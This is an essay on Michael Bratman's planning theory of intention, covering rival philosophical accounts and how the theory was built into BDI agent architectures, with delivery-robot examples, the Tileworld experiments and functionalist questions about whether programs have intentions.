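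*Future intentions, plans, and the problem of Buridan's Ass* sets out this difficulty together with another. If it is rational to intend each of two things, it should be rational to intend both. Judgements of desirability don't combine in this way, since it might be desirable to work late on Monday, and also on Tuesday, but not to do both. The article also argues that Bratman's appeal to plans leaves the tie unsolved, because his theory gives no way to choose between the options either. This is true, but Bratman's objection requires only that someone who has broken a tie is in a new state that her desires and judgements of desirability do not account for.

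### What plans do

Bratman (1987) worked out his alternative, the planning theory, in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*. Earlier writers had started from intentional action and tried to extend their account to intentions for the future. Bratman started with intentions for the future and asked why we bother to form them when we could decide what to do when the time comes.

Bratman gave two reasons. Deliberation takes time and attention, which are often short when we have to act, so it helps to do some of it earlier. We also need to coordinate our activities with each other and with other people's, which is possible only if we settle some things in advance.

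Bratman, in *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), illustrates the theory with his intention to fly back to San Francisco on a Sunday evening. He hasn't yet decided how to get to the airport, and because he intends to fly, he has to work that out. An afternoon limousine would get him there, but he also plans to see an old friend that afternoon, so he doesn't consider it. That leaves a taxi or a bus after the meeting, and he weighs speed and convenience against cost only for these two. If he settles on a taxi at six, he will normally try to take one then. In the meantime he doesn't keep asking himself whether to fly home.

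His intention thus controls what he does when the time comes. Until then, he doesn't readily reconsider it, and it leads him to reason about means and rule out incompatible options. If he merely desired to be home on Sunday, a desire to stay another night could outweigh that one without his changing any plan. The intention is also part of an incomplete plan, which leaves out the airport transfer. If he had waited to form the plan until he knew every detail, it would have been no use to the person meeting him on arrival.

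Intentions that play these roles are subject to three norms. The norm of consistency requires that a person's intentions fit together into one plan that could succeed in full if her beliefs were true. You can rationally want to play basketball and to finish a paper this afternoon, knowing that there is no time for both, but it is a mistake to *intend* to do both. The norm of means-end coherence requires a person to add the necessary steps to her plan in time. Someone who intends to fly on Sunday and believes that she must book a seat by Friday is irrational if she lets Friday pass without deciding to book one, unless she gives up the trip. The norm of stability requires that she not reopen settled questions too readily.

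A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of Bratman's later book *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance* describes such requirements as part of what it is to have a plan, and says that Bratman also treats them as demands of practical rationality.

Elijah Millgram, who wrote the review, takes Bratman to mean that anyone who disregards them shows that she is incompetent. But Bratman doesn't think that forming an intention creates a reason of the ordinary kind. If it did, you could give yourself a reason to do something foolish just by deciding to do it. Intentions shape which questions come up and which answers are open to the agent, and their authority depends on how well planning serves her rational desires overall.

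### The video game

What Bratman calls the "Simple View" is the claim that doing something intentionally always involves intending to do it. This claim can't be true if intentions have to be consistent with one another, and Bratman argues against it with a series of three cases.

A player guides a missile towards a target in a difficult video game. She doubts that she will succeed, but she hits the target through skill, and so hits it intentionally. Now suppose that she plays two such games at once, one with each hand, and hits target 1 but misses target 2. She still hits target 1 intentionally. Finally, suppose that the games are linked so that nobody can hit both targets. The machines shut down if she is about to hit both at once. She knows this, but she plays both games because there is a reward for hitting either target and playing both improves her chance of winning it. She tries for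 each target and hits target 1.

On the Simple View, she must have intended to hit target 1. She was trying just as hard, and in the same way, to hit target 2, so she must have intended to hit that as well. But she knew she couldn't hit both, so having both intentions would have been irrational. Since her strategy was sensible, she had neither intention, and the Simple View is false.

Defenders of the Simple View might reply that the consistency norm applies only to intentions for the future. Bratman answers that an intention to play this afternoon is part of the player's plan for the day and remains part of it when the afternoon comes. They might say instead that the reward justifies having inconsistent intentions. But to pursue the reward she only has to try for each target, and she can intend to try for each without intending to hit each. A third reply is that what she did intentionally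 was to hit one of the two targets. That would be right if she had fired a single shot at the pair, hoping to hit either, but she tracked target 1 separately, adjusted her aim to it, and stopped when she saw that she had hit it.

Bratman concludes that a person who does something intentionally normally intends *something*, though not necessarily what she does. He says that hitting target 1 is in the "motivational potential" of the player's intention, meaning that she can hit it intentionally while carrying out that intention. As Bratman admits, the term labels the difference between what she intends and what she does intentionally, but it doesn't explain when an unintended action counts as intentional.

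### The two bombers

Intending something also differs from merely expecting it. Bratman imagines a runner who intends to run a marathon and knows that it will wear down her sneakers. She doesn't intend to wear them down, and one sign of this is that she gives no thought to how to do it. If she also intends to reach the track by nine, she will think about how to get there. Yet if the sneakers are a family heirloom and she notices during the race that she is ruining them, we may well say that she ruins them intentionally.

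Bratman's 1987 book applies the distinction to two pilots whom moral philosophers had already discussed. Terror Bomber plans to bomb a school, killing the children to terrorise the enemy population. Strategic Bomber plans to bomb a munitions plant, knowing that this will also destroy the school next door and kill the children. He has worried about this a great deal, but has decided that the military gain outweighs their deaths. Terror Bomber intends to kill the children as a means to victory, while Strategic Bomber, it seems, only expects to kill them.

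The roles of intention explain this difference. If both men learn that the school will close for the day, Terror Bomber must choose another time or target, while Strategic Bomber need not and will probably be relieved. Terror Bomber would also have to rule out any other operation that would lead the enemy to evacuate the children, while Strategic Bomber could order one. Di Nucci notes in *Strategic Bombing, Causal Beliefs, and Double Effect* that Bratman doesn't deny that Strategic Bomber kills the children intentionally.

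Many people think the difference matters morally, because it may sometimes be permissible to cause a harm as a side effect when it would be wrong to intend it. Bratman said his main interest was in the psychology rather than in this principle, in a passage reproduced in Information Philosopher's *Double Effect*. Di Nucci asks where the difference in intention could come from if both pilots want to weaken the enemy and both believe that either killing the children or destroying the plant would do it. He compares the case to a tie between equally good options. Bratman can accept the comparison, at least as far as the pilots' motives go, since he thinks people in a tie can settle on different plans. Di Nucci's moral point is harder to answer. A pilot who thinks destroying the plant would work just as well and still sets out to kill children has already made a monstrous choice, and we may not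 need a distinction between means and side effects to say what is wrong with him.

### When to stick to a plan

In "Intending", Davidson compared an intention to "an interim report", and saw no general reason to act on it if one's view of the situation turned out to be wrong. Bratman replies that this overlooks the time and effort that reconsidering takes. You have to think again if you learn that you can't do what you intended, but not if you learn of a further reason in favour of your plan. The interesting cases lie between these, where it is less clear whether you should reconsider. For example, you might arrive at the theatre and find that the tickets cost more than you expected, or hear on the way that a string quartet is playing nearby.

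The delivery robot settled on the short corridor when it put the chance that the corridor was open at 0.7. As it sets off, it receives a report that lowers the chance to 0.6. The corridor journey now takes on average

$$10 - 8 \times 0.6 = 5.2 \text{ minutes},$$

against 5 by the long route. A robot choosing afresh would take the long route. But suppose that reconsidering costs half a minute, because the robot has to stop, work out a new route and alter the other errands it has arranged around the old one. It would spend 0.5 minutes to save 0.2, so it does better to keep to the corridor.

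In general, switching saves 5 − 8*p* minutes, where *p* is the chance that the corridor is open. If *p* is above 0.625, reconsidering would not change the plan. If *p* is between 0.5625 and 0.625, reconsidering would change the plan, but the change would save less time than the reconsidering took. Reconsidering is worthwhile only if *p* is below 0.5625.

The robot can't use this rule by working out the saving each time. To find out that switching would save only 0.2 minutes, it has to compare the two routes again, which is some of the work the rule was meant to avoid. People have the same problem. Bratman points out that we rarely deliberate about whether to deliberate, and that we would get hopelessly tangled up if we did so regularly. Instead, we rely on habits, such as carrying on unless something looks badly wrong. He therefore asks whether a person's *habits* of reconsidering serve her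 rational desires well enough in the long run. If they do, and they lead her to keep a plan that was reasonable when she made it, it is reasonable for her to carry it out.

Some invented figures show how a habit can do better than thinking carefully every time. Suppose the robot receives a hundred reports. Eighty lower the chance that the corridor is open to 0.6, so switching would save 0.2 minutes each time. The other twenty are camera reports of a barrier, which lower the chance to 0.25, so switching would save 3 minutes each time. A robot that always reconsiders saves 76 minutes by switching but spends 50 minutes reconsidering, for a net gain of 26 minutes. A robot that reconsiders only when its camera detects a barrier saves 60 minutes and spends 10, for a net gain of 50. A robot that never reconsiders gains nothing.

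The second robot's habit would occasionally make it late, because it would ignore a report of a serious blockage that came from some other source. On Bratman's view, it could still have been reasonable for the robot to carry on, because no usable habit would lead it to reconsider on exactly the right occasions.

Stability also has benefits besides saving time on deliberation. If you know that your friend tends to keep lunch appointments, you will be more willing to make them and to go out of your way to keep them yourself. Someone writing a book has to make sacrifices in the first year that will be worthwhile only if she is still writing in the third, so it helps her to know that she won't reconsider the whole project after every discouraging week.

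### How much does the theory require?

Bratman's claim is about planning agents. If an agent settles matters in advance, works out the details in stages and fits its other activities around what it has settled, it has states that function as intentions. It doesn't follow that every purposive act needs an intention. If someone unexpectedly throws you a ball and you reach up and catch it, you catch it intentionally, unlike when you blink as it comes towards you. Bratman wasn't sure whether the catch involves an intention. Perhaps it comes from a general intention to protect yourself from flying objects, or perhaps it is intentional without any intention at all.

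The planning theory therefore doesn't rule out a machine that lacks intentions but still does some things for a reason. If it has beliefs and desires, a robot that swerves round a pedestrian might do so because it believes someone is in the way and wants to avoid a collision. Without intentions, though, it could not commit itself on Monday to a delivery on Thursday and arrange the rest of its week around it. Greater speed would not change this in principle. A faster robot has less need to save time on deliberation, but it still has to coordinate with others, who need to know where it will be.

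### Could belief and desire do the same work?

Some philosophers think that Bratman has described intentions correctly but that desires and beliefs can play all the roles he lists. Sinhababu (2013), in *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything*, argues that a human intention is a desire under the right conditions. Suppose a woman wants to be at the library and believes that noon will come and that catching a bus then would help her get there. On Sinhababu's account, she already intends to be at the library if her desire and beliefs would make her set off once she thought it was noon, without any more practical reasoning.

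Such a desire would control her conduct. It would also prompt her to reason about means, because desires direct our attention to possible ways to get what we want. Sinhababu thinks her not reconsidering needs little explanation, since we don't keep reconsidering our beliefs either unless something prompts us to. Her belief that she will be at the library at noon keeps her from planning to be elsewhere then, just as someone who believes he won't be Pope at noon can't intend to issue a papal bull then. The philosopher Michael Ridge had suggested adding a desire not to deliberate any further, but Sinhababu objects that such a desire would make people watch their own minds for signs of deliberation, which we don't usually do when we make up our minds.

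Sinhababu also claims an advantage over Bratman. In one of his examples, Susie has firmly decided to leave Robert, who steals her money. She knows exactly how he will plead with her and how charming he will look. When he pleads, she changes her mind, although she has learned nothing new. Sinhababu explains this by noting that vivid images strengthen desires, and he expects intentions to be as stable as the desires that make them up. This seems to describe many broken resolutions.

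But Bratman's theory allows for Susie's behaviour, because stability is a norm and people sometimes violate norms. Sinhababu says he is not giving an account of what makes action rational, so he and Bratman are partly answering different questions. His reduction may also remove less than it seems to. Once the porter has settled on one of two equally good routes, one pair of belief and desire would move her without further reasoning, whereas before then neither would. That condition looks very much like a description of having settled the matter. Sinhababu could say that one of her desires briefly became stronger, but then the next fluctuation ought to send her the other way, unless her belief about what she will do keeps her to her choice.

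This dispute matters less for machines than one might expect. Sinhababu's account is about human intentions, and he grants that engineers could follow Bratman and build artificial intelligences whose intentions are not composed of beliefs and desires.

### Are the norms on intention really norms on belief?

Sinhababu describes a man, Tim, who intends to stay at a film from six to eight and also to be at a restaurant at seven. Tim believes that he will go to the restaurant at seven and also that he won't, and Sinhababu thinks this is why his intentions seem so odd. Cognitivism is the more general view that intending to do something involves believing that you will do it, and that the norms on intention are therefore just norms on belief. Paul Grice, for example, held that intending to do something consists of willing to do it and believing that you will do it as a result.

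Cognitivism also has a neat explanation of means-end coherence. Suppose you believe that you will fly on Sunday, that you will fly only if you decide to book a seat, and that you won't decide to book one. These beliefs can't all be true, so you have made a mistake in what you believe, whatever your plans.

But people can intend things without believing that they will do them. Bratman's example is a cyclist who intends to stop at a bookshop on his way home but knows that he tends to go into "automatic pilot" while riding. He believes neither that he will stop nor that he won't, but he still plans to. Weakening the belief to "I'm more likely than not to do it" doesn't help. If you think you have a 60 per cent chance of doing each of two unrelated things, you have only a 36 per cent chance of doing both, so you could rationally intend each but not the pair. Intentions that can't be combined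 would be no use for planning.

People can also be wrong about what they intend. Suppose a traveller intends to fly on Sunday and knows she has to settle on a way of getting to the airport. She believes she has settled on a taxi, but she is misremembering and never did. Her beliefs fit together, but her plan is still incomplete. A cognitivist can point out that one of her beliefs is false, but he needed to show that her beliefs conflict with one another.

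### Do the norms bind at all?

Bratman defends the norms on practical grounds, because agents who follow them tend to get more of what they rationally want. This invites an objection that the philosopher J. J. C. Smart made against moral theories that justify rules by their good consequences. If you accept a rule only because following it usually turns out well, you seem to have no reason to follow it when you can see that this time it won't. Smart called following it anyway superstitious "rule-worship", and sticking to a plan because the habit is generally useful can look equally superstitious.

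Bratman accepts part of the objection. If it is obvious to you that dropping your plan would be better, even allowing for the effort of reconsidering, you ought to reconsider, unless you have some reason to distrust your judgement. Habits govern only cases where this isn't obvious. The philosopher Edward McClennen thought this conceded too much, and argued the point with a puzzle from Gregory Kavka. A billionaire will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight, you intend to drink a toxin the following afternoon. The toxin will make you ill but won't kill you. In McClennen's version, a machine also tests whether you are capable of carrying out your intention. You will have the money by morning, so in the afternoon you will have no reason to drink. But if you know this at midnight, how can you intend to drink? McClennen recommends being someone who sticks to such plans, since such a person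 gets the million. Bratman thinks it would be silly to drink once the afternoon comes.

He suggests that the answer may be different for someone building a machine. A designer can choose whichever strategy for reconsidering works best overall, even if it sometimes makes the machine stick to a plan that it would obviously do better to drop. The designer does not have to follow the strategy when the same kind of reason that justified it counts against following it. This would be true of the delivery robot, but less clearly true of a machine that could ask for itself why it should follow its strategy, because Smart's question would then arise for the machine.

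Bratman's later work tries to explain what is wrong with a planner's inconsistency even when it does no harm on a particular occasion. He argues that the norms reflect what it takes for a planning agent to govern itself. In a review of *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, Bratman's 2018 collection of essays on the subject, Stone places the book in a three-decade debate over the planning theory. On Bratman's view, a person with inconsistent plans hasn't settled where she stands on what to do, so nothing coherent can govern her actions. This gives someone who cares about governing her own life a reason to follow the norms, but it is less clear whether it gives a reason to someone who doesn't care.

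### The challenge from reinforcement learning

A more recent objection is that Bratman has the order of planning wrong. *Plans, Planning, and Intention* (2026), an anonymous conference abstract, attributes to him the claims that forming an intention comes before planning and ends deliberation, and that it switches us from thinking about ends to thinking about means. It argues that reinforcement learning, an approach to learning and choice widely used in cognitive science, gives reason to doubt both claims.

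In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, observes the outcome, and adjusts its estimate of how good the action is according to how far the outcome differed from what it expected. In the "model-based" form, it also learns how likely each action is to lead from one state to another, so it can simulate sequences of actions and compare their expected outcomes before acting. The abstract proposes that planning just is this kind of simulation. If so, the agent decides by planning, and an intention can form no earlier than the plan.

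Some of the evidence comes from two-stage tasks. Suppose a left-hand button usually leads to a red screen and a right-hand button usually leads to a blue one, and each screen offers a further choice that may bring a reward. You press left, happen to reach the blue screen, and win. If you simply repeated whatever had worked, you would press left again. If you were using a model of the task, you would be more inclined to press right, because that button is more likely to lead to the blue screen. The abstract reports that people's first choices in such tasks often reflect the probabilities linking the stages as well as past rewards, and concludes that people select means and ends together.

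This is good evidence that people consider means while deciding what to do, and against the view that we first choose an end and only then ask how to achieve it. Bratman needn't hold that view. He can allow that someone compared flights, hotels and trains before deciding to travel on Sunday. He claims that her decision leaves many details open and then limits how she fills them in. She may simulate several ways of reaching the airport, but she no longer simulates staying another week. The two-stage tasks don't test this claim, because they are over in moments and nobody has to keep a decision while doing other things.

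Reinforcement learning may even need something like an intention. The abstract mentions "options", which bundle many small movements into a larger course of action, such as getting a drink. In the standard version, an agent normally follows its chosen option until a stopping condition is met, without comparing all the alternatives again at every step. Until then, the option controls the agent's behaviour and is not readily reconsidered. This meets only some of Bratman's conditions for an intention, since the option would also have to shape the agent's other plans. Two robots could use the same simulation to choose the corridor, but if one reran it every second while the other kept to its choice and planned the afternoon around it, only the second would have an intention on Bratman's theory.

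## Can intention be built into a program?

Bratman's theory could almost serve as a specification for a program. It describes what an intention does between the time someone forms it and the time they act, and it doesn't require the intention to be made of anything in particular. In the 1980s computer scientists began building programs with states that play this role and testing whether such states are useful. These programs are good evidence that a machine can have a state that works like an intention. It is much harder to tell whether that state is about anything, as an intention must be.

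### The 1988 architecture

Bratman worked on one of the early designs with two AI researchers. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) starts from a gap between decision theory and AI planning. Decision theory compares options but takes the list of options as given. The planning programs of the time could find a sequence of actions that led to a goal, but most were designed as if the world would not change during the search. A real agent has to both find options and weigh them, and the longer this takes, the more likely it is that the facts it started from have changed.

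Their imagined agent has four stores of information. The first holds its beliefs and the second its desires. The third, the plan library, holds recipes, which are beliefs about which actions would achieve which results under which conditions. The fourth holds its intentions, which are the plans it has adopted, and the agent can know a recipe without being committed to using it.

Suppose the agent intends to read a certain book today. A part of the program called the means-end reasoner proposes ways to complete this plan, such as borrowing the book from the library or buying it at a shop. Another part, the opportunity analyser, proposes options when something changes in the agent's surroundings. A compatibility filter then removes every option that conflicts with what the agent already intends. If the agent plans to spend all its cash at lunch, the filter removes the option of paying cash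 for the book but keeps the option of going to the shop, since the agent could use a card. Deliberation then compares the remaining options, based on the agent's beliefs and desires, and adds the chosen one to the agent's plans.

The filter is worth having only if it takes much less computation than deliberation. It might, for example, reject any option that overlaps in time with a planned activity. A filter this crude will make mistakes. Bratman and his co-authors call a filter "leaky" when it lets through an option that conflicts with the agent's plans, and "clogged" when it blocks one that doesn't.

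An agent should sometimes consider an option that conflicts with one of its plans. The design therefore includes a filter override, a set of conditions, any of which makes the agent weigh a conflicting option against the plan. The agent may still decide to keep the plan. Bratman and colleagues call the agent "cautious" when a conflicting option makes it reconsider, and "bold" when it carries on without reconsidering.

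They illustrate the difference with a robot, Rosie, that repairs computer equipment. Rosie sets off to fix a faulty screen, intending to replace the picture tube, and brings a new tube along. They then give six versions of what happens next.

| What Rosie finds | What Rosie does | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|
| The contrast was turned down | Reconsiders, and turns it up | Yes, because this is far cheaper |
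| The old tube is repairable | Reconsiders, and repairs it | No, because the small gain isn't worth the deliberation |
| The old tube is repairable but near the end of its life | Reconsiders, and replaces it anyway | No, because nothing changes |
| A spare tube, worse than the one Rosie brought | Carries on | Yes |
| A spare tube, slightly better, and easy to compare | Carries on | No, because a quick comparison was worth making |
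| A spare tube, slightly better, but comparing would hold up important work | Carries on | Yes |

In the last case, Rosie uses the worse tube but would have chosen the better one after thinking about it. This does not count against the design, because the better tube's advantage would not have justified the extra thinking.

Bratman and his co-authors think no override could make Rosie reconsider only when this would lead to a worthwhile change. They add that with such an override, Rosie could adopt the new option whenever the override was triggered and never deliberate. The override has to be a rough guide, so a designer who makes Rosie less likely to deliberate fruitlessly also makes it more likely to miss good opportunities. An agent might adjust its own override, making it less sensitive after too much fruitless deliberation and more sensitive after too many missed chances.

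The 1988 paper is only an outline, and leaves open how deliberation works and what conditions the override should contain. Cariani, in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, points out that the two layers are unnecessary when a task is simple enough for the agent to compare all its options all the time. The delivery robot choosing between two routes may be such a case. Cariani doubts that planning in general will ever be this simple, and cites deciding when to change the subject of a conversation and planning a half-finished work of art as harder cases.

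### One cycle of a BDI system

Programs with separate stores of beliefs, desires and intentions became known as BDI systems. According to the survey *BDI Agent Architectures*, the model has been the basis of much research on autonomous agents for thirty years. Rao and Georgeff's *BDI Agents* (1995) gave what became a standard description of how such a system runs.

Rao and Georgeff also explained why an engineer would want all three stores. A system that can sense only part of its surroundings at a time has to remember the rest, so it needs beliefs. It needs desires because people ask it to do several things, perhaps not all of them possible together. If the world changes about as fast as the system can compute, recomputing the best action at every moment takes too long. But computing once and carrying on to the end, as an ordinary program does, is risky because the chosen action may stop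 making sense halfway through. As a compromise, the system stores its chosen course of action, which Rao and Georgeff call its intentions, and reconsiders it only now and then.

The system repeats one cycle of steps. For example, handing the delivery robot a parcel for the mail room puts an event in the robot's queue.

1. The robot reads the queue and lists its options. Each plan in its library has a triggering event and a precondition. The arrival of a parcel triggers the plan "deliver it", whose precondition is that the parcel is in the tray.
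2. It deliberates and selects one or more of the options.
3. It adds what it selected to its intentions. "Deliver the parcel" now has a subgoal, "get to the mail room", for which the library contains a corridor plan and a long-route plan. In later cycles the robot picks the corridor and places this more detailed plan on top of the general one, forming a stack.
4. If the intentions include a simple action that is due now, such as driving forward a metre, the robot performs it.
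5. It collects any new events. This time the camera reports a barrier across the corridor.
6. It drops the desires and intentions that it has fulfilled.
7. It drops the ones that have become impossible.

Once the report has changed the robot's entry for the corridor, the robot drops its plan to use the corridor, because the plan's precondition no longer holds. It keeps the underlying intention to deliver the parcel. It still needs a way to get to the mail room, so in a later cycle it adopts the long route, without having to reconsider whether to deliver the parcel. Bratman described the same structure in his own plan to fly home, in which he could change how he got to the airport without reconsidering whether to fly.

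Rao and Georgeff let the designer decide how firmly a system commits to its plans. A "blindly committed" robot would reject the camera's report because it conflicts with the plan. A "single-minded" robot revises its beliefs and drops a plan if its new beliefs show that the plan is hopeless. An "open-minded" robot will also drop a plan when its desires change, for instance if the sender no longer wants the parcel delivered.

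Their main example was OASIS, an air-traffic system being tested at Sydney airport on live radar data. It ran up to seventy or eighty agents at once, including one for each arriving aircraft. The agent that scheduled the landings was single-minded, meaning that it kept to its chosen sequence until all the aircraft had landed or it no longer believed that the next one could arrive on time. If the wind changed, it kept the sequence as long as every aircraft could still meet its time, whereas classical decision theory would require it to work out the whole sequence again.

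Rao and Georgeff also report that changing the pilots' tactics in an air combat simulator used to take two months. After programmers replaced the old rules with plans of this kind, it took less than a day. This is a good reason to write software in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions, though it might show only that *programmers* find it easy to think in these terms.

### Cohen and Levesque's definition

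The last two steps of the cycle match a definition that Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque had already given in *Persistence, Intention, and Commitment* (1990). They wanted principles that would both specify artificial agents and approximate a theory of human action. They took belief and goal as basic and defined intention in terms of them.

An agent has a *persistent goal* that something be so if it has the goal that this be so at some later time, believes that it is not so yet, and will not give up the goal before it believes either that it has been achieved or that it never will be. In simplified notation, with *x* for the agent and *p* for what it wants to be so,

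$$\mathrm{PGoal}(x,p) = \mathrm{Goal}(x,\Diamond p) \wedge \mathrm{Bel}(x,\neg p) \wedge \big[\mathrm{Goal}(x,\Diamond p)\ \text{until}\ \mathrm{Bel}(x,p)\vee\mathrm{Bel}(x,\Box\neg p)\big].$$

Here ◇*p* means that *p* will be true at some time, and □¬*p* means that it never will be. To *intend* an action *a* is then to have a persistent goal of having done it, having believed just beforehand that one was about to do it:

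$$\mathrm{Intend}(x,a) = \mathrm{PGoal}\big(x,\ \mathrm{Done}(x,\ \mathrm{Bel}(x,\mathrm{Next}\ a)?\,;\,a)\big).$$

The question mark indicates a test that the agent must pass just before doing *a*. Without this test, a robot that meant to enter the mail room but skidded through the door by accident would count as having done what it intended.

The definition accounts neatly for side effects. Strategic Bomber expects his attack on the munitions plant to kill the children in the school next door. If he heard that the school had closed for the day, he would stop planning around their deaths, without believing that they were already dead or that nothing could ever kill them. Their deaths are therefore not a persistent goal, and he does not intend them.

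Taken literally, the definition describes a fanatic, who could never abandon a plan even if it became pointless or something better turned up. Cohen and Levesque therefore allow an agent to hold a goal relative to a further condition, and to drop the goal when it no longer believes that the condition holds. For example, the robot might intend to deliver the parcel only as long as the sender wants it delivered. The condition can also be that *another* agent intends something, which gives a first account of how agents make commitments to each other.

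One objection to the definition is that persistence limits when an agent may drop a goal but doesn't require the agent to do anything about it in the meantime. Suppose the robot has the persistent goal of having delivered a parcel by Friday, but it never looks for a route and the parcel stays in its tray. On Friday night it concludes that delivery by Friday is now impossible and drops the goal. The robot has satisfied the definition all week, but a person who did nothing about a plan would hardly seem to have intended to carry it out. Cohen and Levesque could reply that their definition is meant for rational agents, and that other principles would make a rational agent act. But then persistence alone is not enough for intention, because those principles supply part of what we mean by the word.

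Other logics leave intention undefined and treat it as a basic notion alongside belief and goal, as *Intention is commitment with expectation* explains. Rao and Georgeff do this by giving an agent three sets of possible futures: those it believes possible, those it desires and those it intends. An aircraft agent may believe many futures possible because the wind could vary, desire those in which the plane lands on time, and intend the desired futures that use the least fuel.

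This disagreement resembles the one between Sinhababu and Bratman over whether human intentions are made of desires and beliefs. Cariani argues that intentions and mere desires have different functions in a planning program, which is reason enough to treat them separately, whatever intentions are made of.

### The Tileworld experiments

Bratman argued that commitment saves an agent time and effort. Martha Pollack and Marc Ringuette built a simulated world, Tileworld, to test this. In it, one agent moves up, down or sideways on a square grid that contains obstacles, loose tiles and holes. The agent scores points by pushing tiles into a hole until the hole is full, and new holes keep appearing.

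As Cariani explains, one version of the agent estimated the value of a hole by dividing its score by the walking involved:

$$LV(h) = \frac{\text{score}(h)}{\text{dist}(a,h) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} 2\,\text{dist}(h,t_i)},$$

where *a* is the agent and *t₁* to *tₙ* are the tiles it needs. The distance to each tile counts twice because the agent has to fetch it. Take a hole worth 12 points, four steps away, which needs one tile lying a step from the hole. Its value is 12 ÷ (4 + 2) = 2 points a step. A second hole, worth 30 points, is only two steps away but needs two tiles, which lie three and five steps from it. Its value is 30 ÷ (2 + 6 + 10), or about 1.7.

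Pollack and Ringuette's filter override made the agent reconsider whenever a new hole was worth more than the current one by at least a set margin, regardless of the distances. Suppose the margin is 10 points and the agent is on its way to the 12-point hole. It ignores a new 20-point hole, but if the 30-point hole appears, it stops to calculate, finds that the new hole is the worse choice, and goes on as before. Like Rosie when the old tube was near the end of its life, it has been cautious for nothing. But subtracting two scores is so easy that the agent can do it every time, and it only occasionally has to do the longer calculation.

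David Kinny and Michael Georgeff ran the best-known experiments in 1991, using a simpler Tileworld in which the agent only had to reach a hole to score. They replaced the override with a fixed schedule for reconsidering plans. A cautious agent reconsidered at every step, a bold agent only after finishing its current plan, and a third kind after a fixed number of steps. They varied how fast the world changed relative to the agent's speed, and measured each agent's score as a share of the points it could have won.

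The bold agent did better when the world changed slowly, and the cautious agent did better when it changed very fast. Suppose, to take invented figures, that a hole is ten steps away and making a plan takes as long as one step. The bold agent plans once and arrives after 11 units of time, while the cautious agent plans before every step and arrives after 20. If the hole is still there, the cautious agent has wasted nine units. But if the hole disappears after the third step, the bold agent walks seven more steps to an empty square, while the cautious agent detects the change the next time it plans. The time needed to plan also matters, because if making a plan took as long as five steps, the cautious agent would need 60 units to arrive, and in a fast-changing world it might seldom reach a hole before it disappeared.

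Commitment can therefore be useful even to an agent whose only goal is a high score. The bold agent in a slow world did better because it didn't keep checking whether it was doing the best thing. This supports Bratman's claim that an agent with limited time to think benefits from not reconsidering some decisions. The Tileworld experiment doesn't test his other main claim, that intentions help agents to coordinate, because its agent is alone.

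Cariani also argues that a timetable is a poor guide to when an agent should reconsider, since that depends on how the agent and its surroundings have changed, not on how much time has passed. He says Pollack and Ringuette's rule does respond to changes but fits only one task. An agent that needed to reach a target score as soon as possible, for instance, might do best to fill a small hole nearby. He proposes that an agent should reconsider when a conflicting option is good enough by a single criterion that takes almost no effort to check. He also objects to calling an agent that never changes its plans "bold", and prefers "stubborn".

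### McDermott's complaint

Bratman, Rao and the others wrote about their programs' beliefs and intentions, but programmers can give a data structure any name they like. McDermott (1976) had already complained about this habit in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, calling such names "wishful mnemonics". An article in the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's describes these as names for what the programmer would like the program to do, rather than what it actually does.

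The web page *wishful mnemonics* (2023) takes from the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell a passage in which McDermott writes that someone who calls the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND" is "(until proven innocent) merely begging the question" and may mislead many people, above all himself. McDermott advised calling the loop "G0034" instead and seeing whether anyone could still be convinced that it implemented some part of understanding. He also gave the name "GOAL" as an example.

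The same test works for the delivery robot. Suppose an engineer replaces the word "INTENTION" with "G0034" throughout its program. The robot behaves exactly as before, so the word was not what made the state an intention, if it is one. Now suppose that another robot records its next destination in a file called "INTENTION", but no other part of its program ever reads the file. If the file were renamed too, nobody would think it was an intention. In the first robot, G0034 would still keep the robot on a chosen course and prompt it to find a route. Someone who studied the program without having seen the old name might well conclude that G0034 was where the robot kept its plans.

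McDermott is therefore demanding evidence, and his complaint does not show that programs lack intentions. He allows that a programmer may be "proven innocent".

### If it does everything an intention does

For functionalists, proving that a program has an intention would mean showing that one of its states has the right causal role. They hold that what makes something a mental state of a certain kind is what causes it, what it causes, and how it interacts with other states. Anything that keeps time and displays it is a clock, whether it contains a pendulum or a quartz crystal. Similarly, a stack of plans in a computer's memory is an intention if it has the whole causal role of one.

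In *Taking the Intentional Stance Seriously, or "Intending" to Improve Cognitive Systems*, Bridewell (2022) argues that "belief" and "intention" mean much less in BDI systems than in everyday life. Besides the roles that Bratman described, we expect people to be able to say what they intend, and to say it truthfully. We expect an intention to direct attention, as when a driver set on changing the radio station misses an exit. We also expect it to work at several levels, so that someone who means to get a pen picks out a particular pen and then moves a hand in a particular way to grasp it.

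Bridewell applies this list to AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. It had the skill to carry out its moves, but it chose each move separately and stored no decision about later ones, so it lacked most of what planning requires. A BDI system does better on planning, though it may do no better on the rest of the list. Bridewell advises anyone who claims that a system has intentions to say which of these roles its states play and why those roles are enough for the task.

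A functionalist can accept all this. If a role is missing, an engineer can try to add it, and nothing on Bridewell's list looks impossible to program. But an intention also interacts with beliefs and desires. If the robot has no beliefs, it cannot rule out options because they conflict with its beliefs, so its stack of plans does not have the role of an intention. The functionalist therefore has to show that the robot's three stores really contain beliefs, desires and intentions. Kibble doubts that they do. He writes that "beliefs" in BDI systems are data structures that represent some aspects of the world, and that it is unclear whether such systems have the conceptual knowledge that Davidson thought a rational creature needs.

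Tileworld shows how hard it is to settle what such a data structure is about. According to Cariani, Pollack and Ringuette meant the game as an abstract picture of a robot carrying messages to people in an office. So the same run of the program can be about filling a hole or bringing a message to someone's desk, depending on how an observer reads it. The agent commits, reconsiders and scores in the same way on both readings. Its state has much of the causal role of an intention within the program, but the researchers, rather than this role, determine what the agent intends.

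A robot with wheels and a camera is harder to reinterpret in this way. Its entry for the corridor changes when a barrier blocks the corridor, and its plans take it to the mail room. Many functionalists would include these connections with the world in the causal role and say that they give the robot's states their content. Others would say that the entry means "corridor" only to the engineers who read it. The experiments cannot show which view is right, because the robot would make the same deliveries either way.

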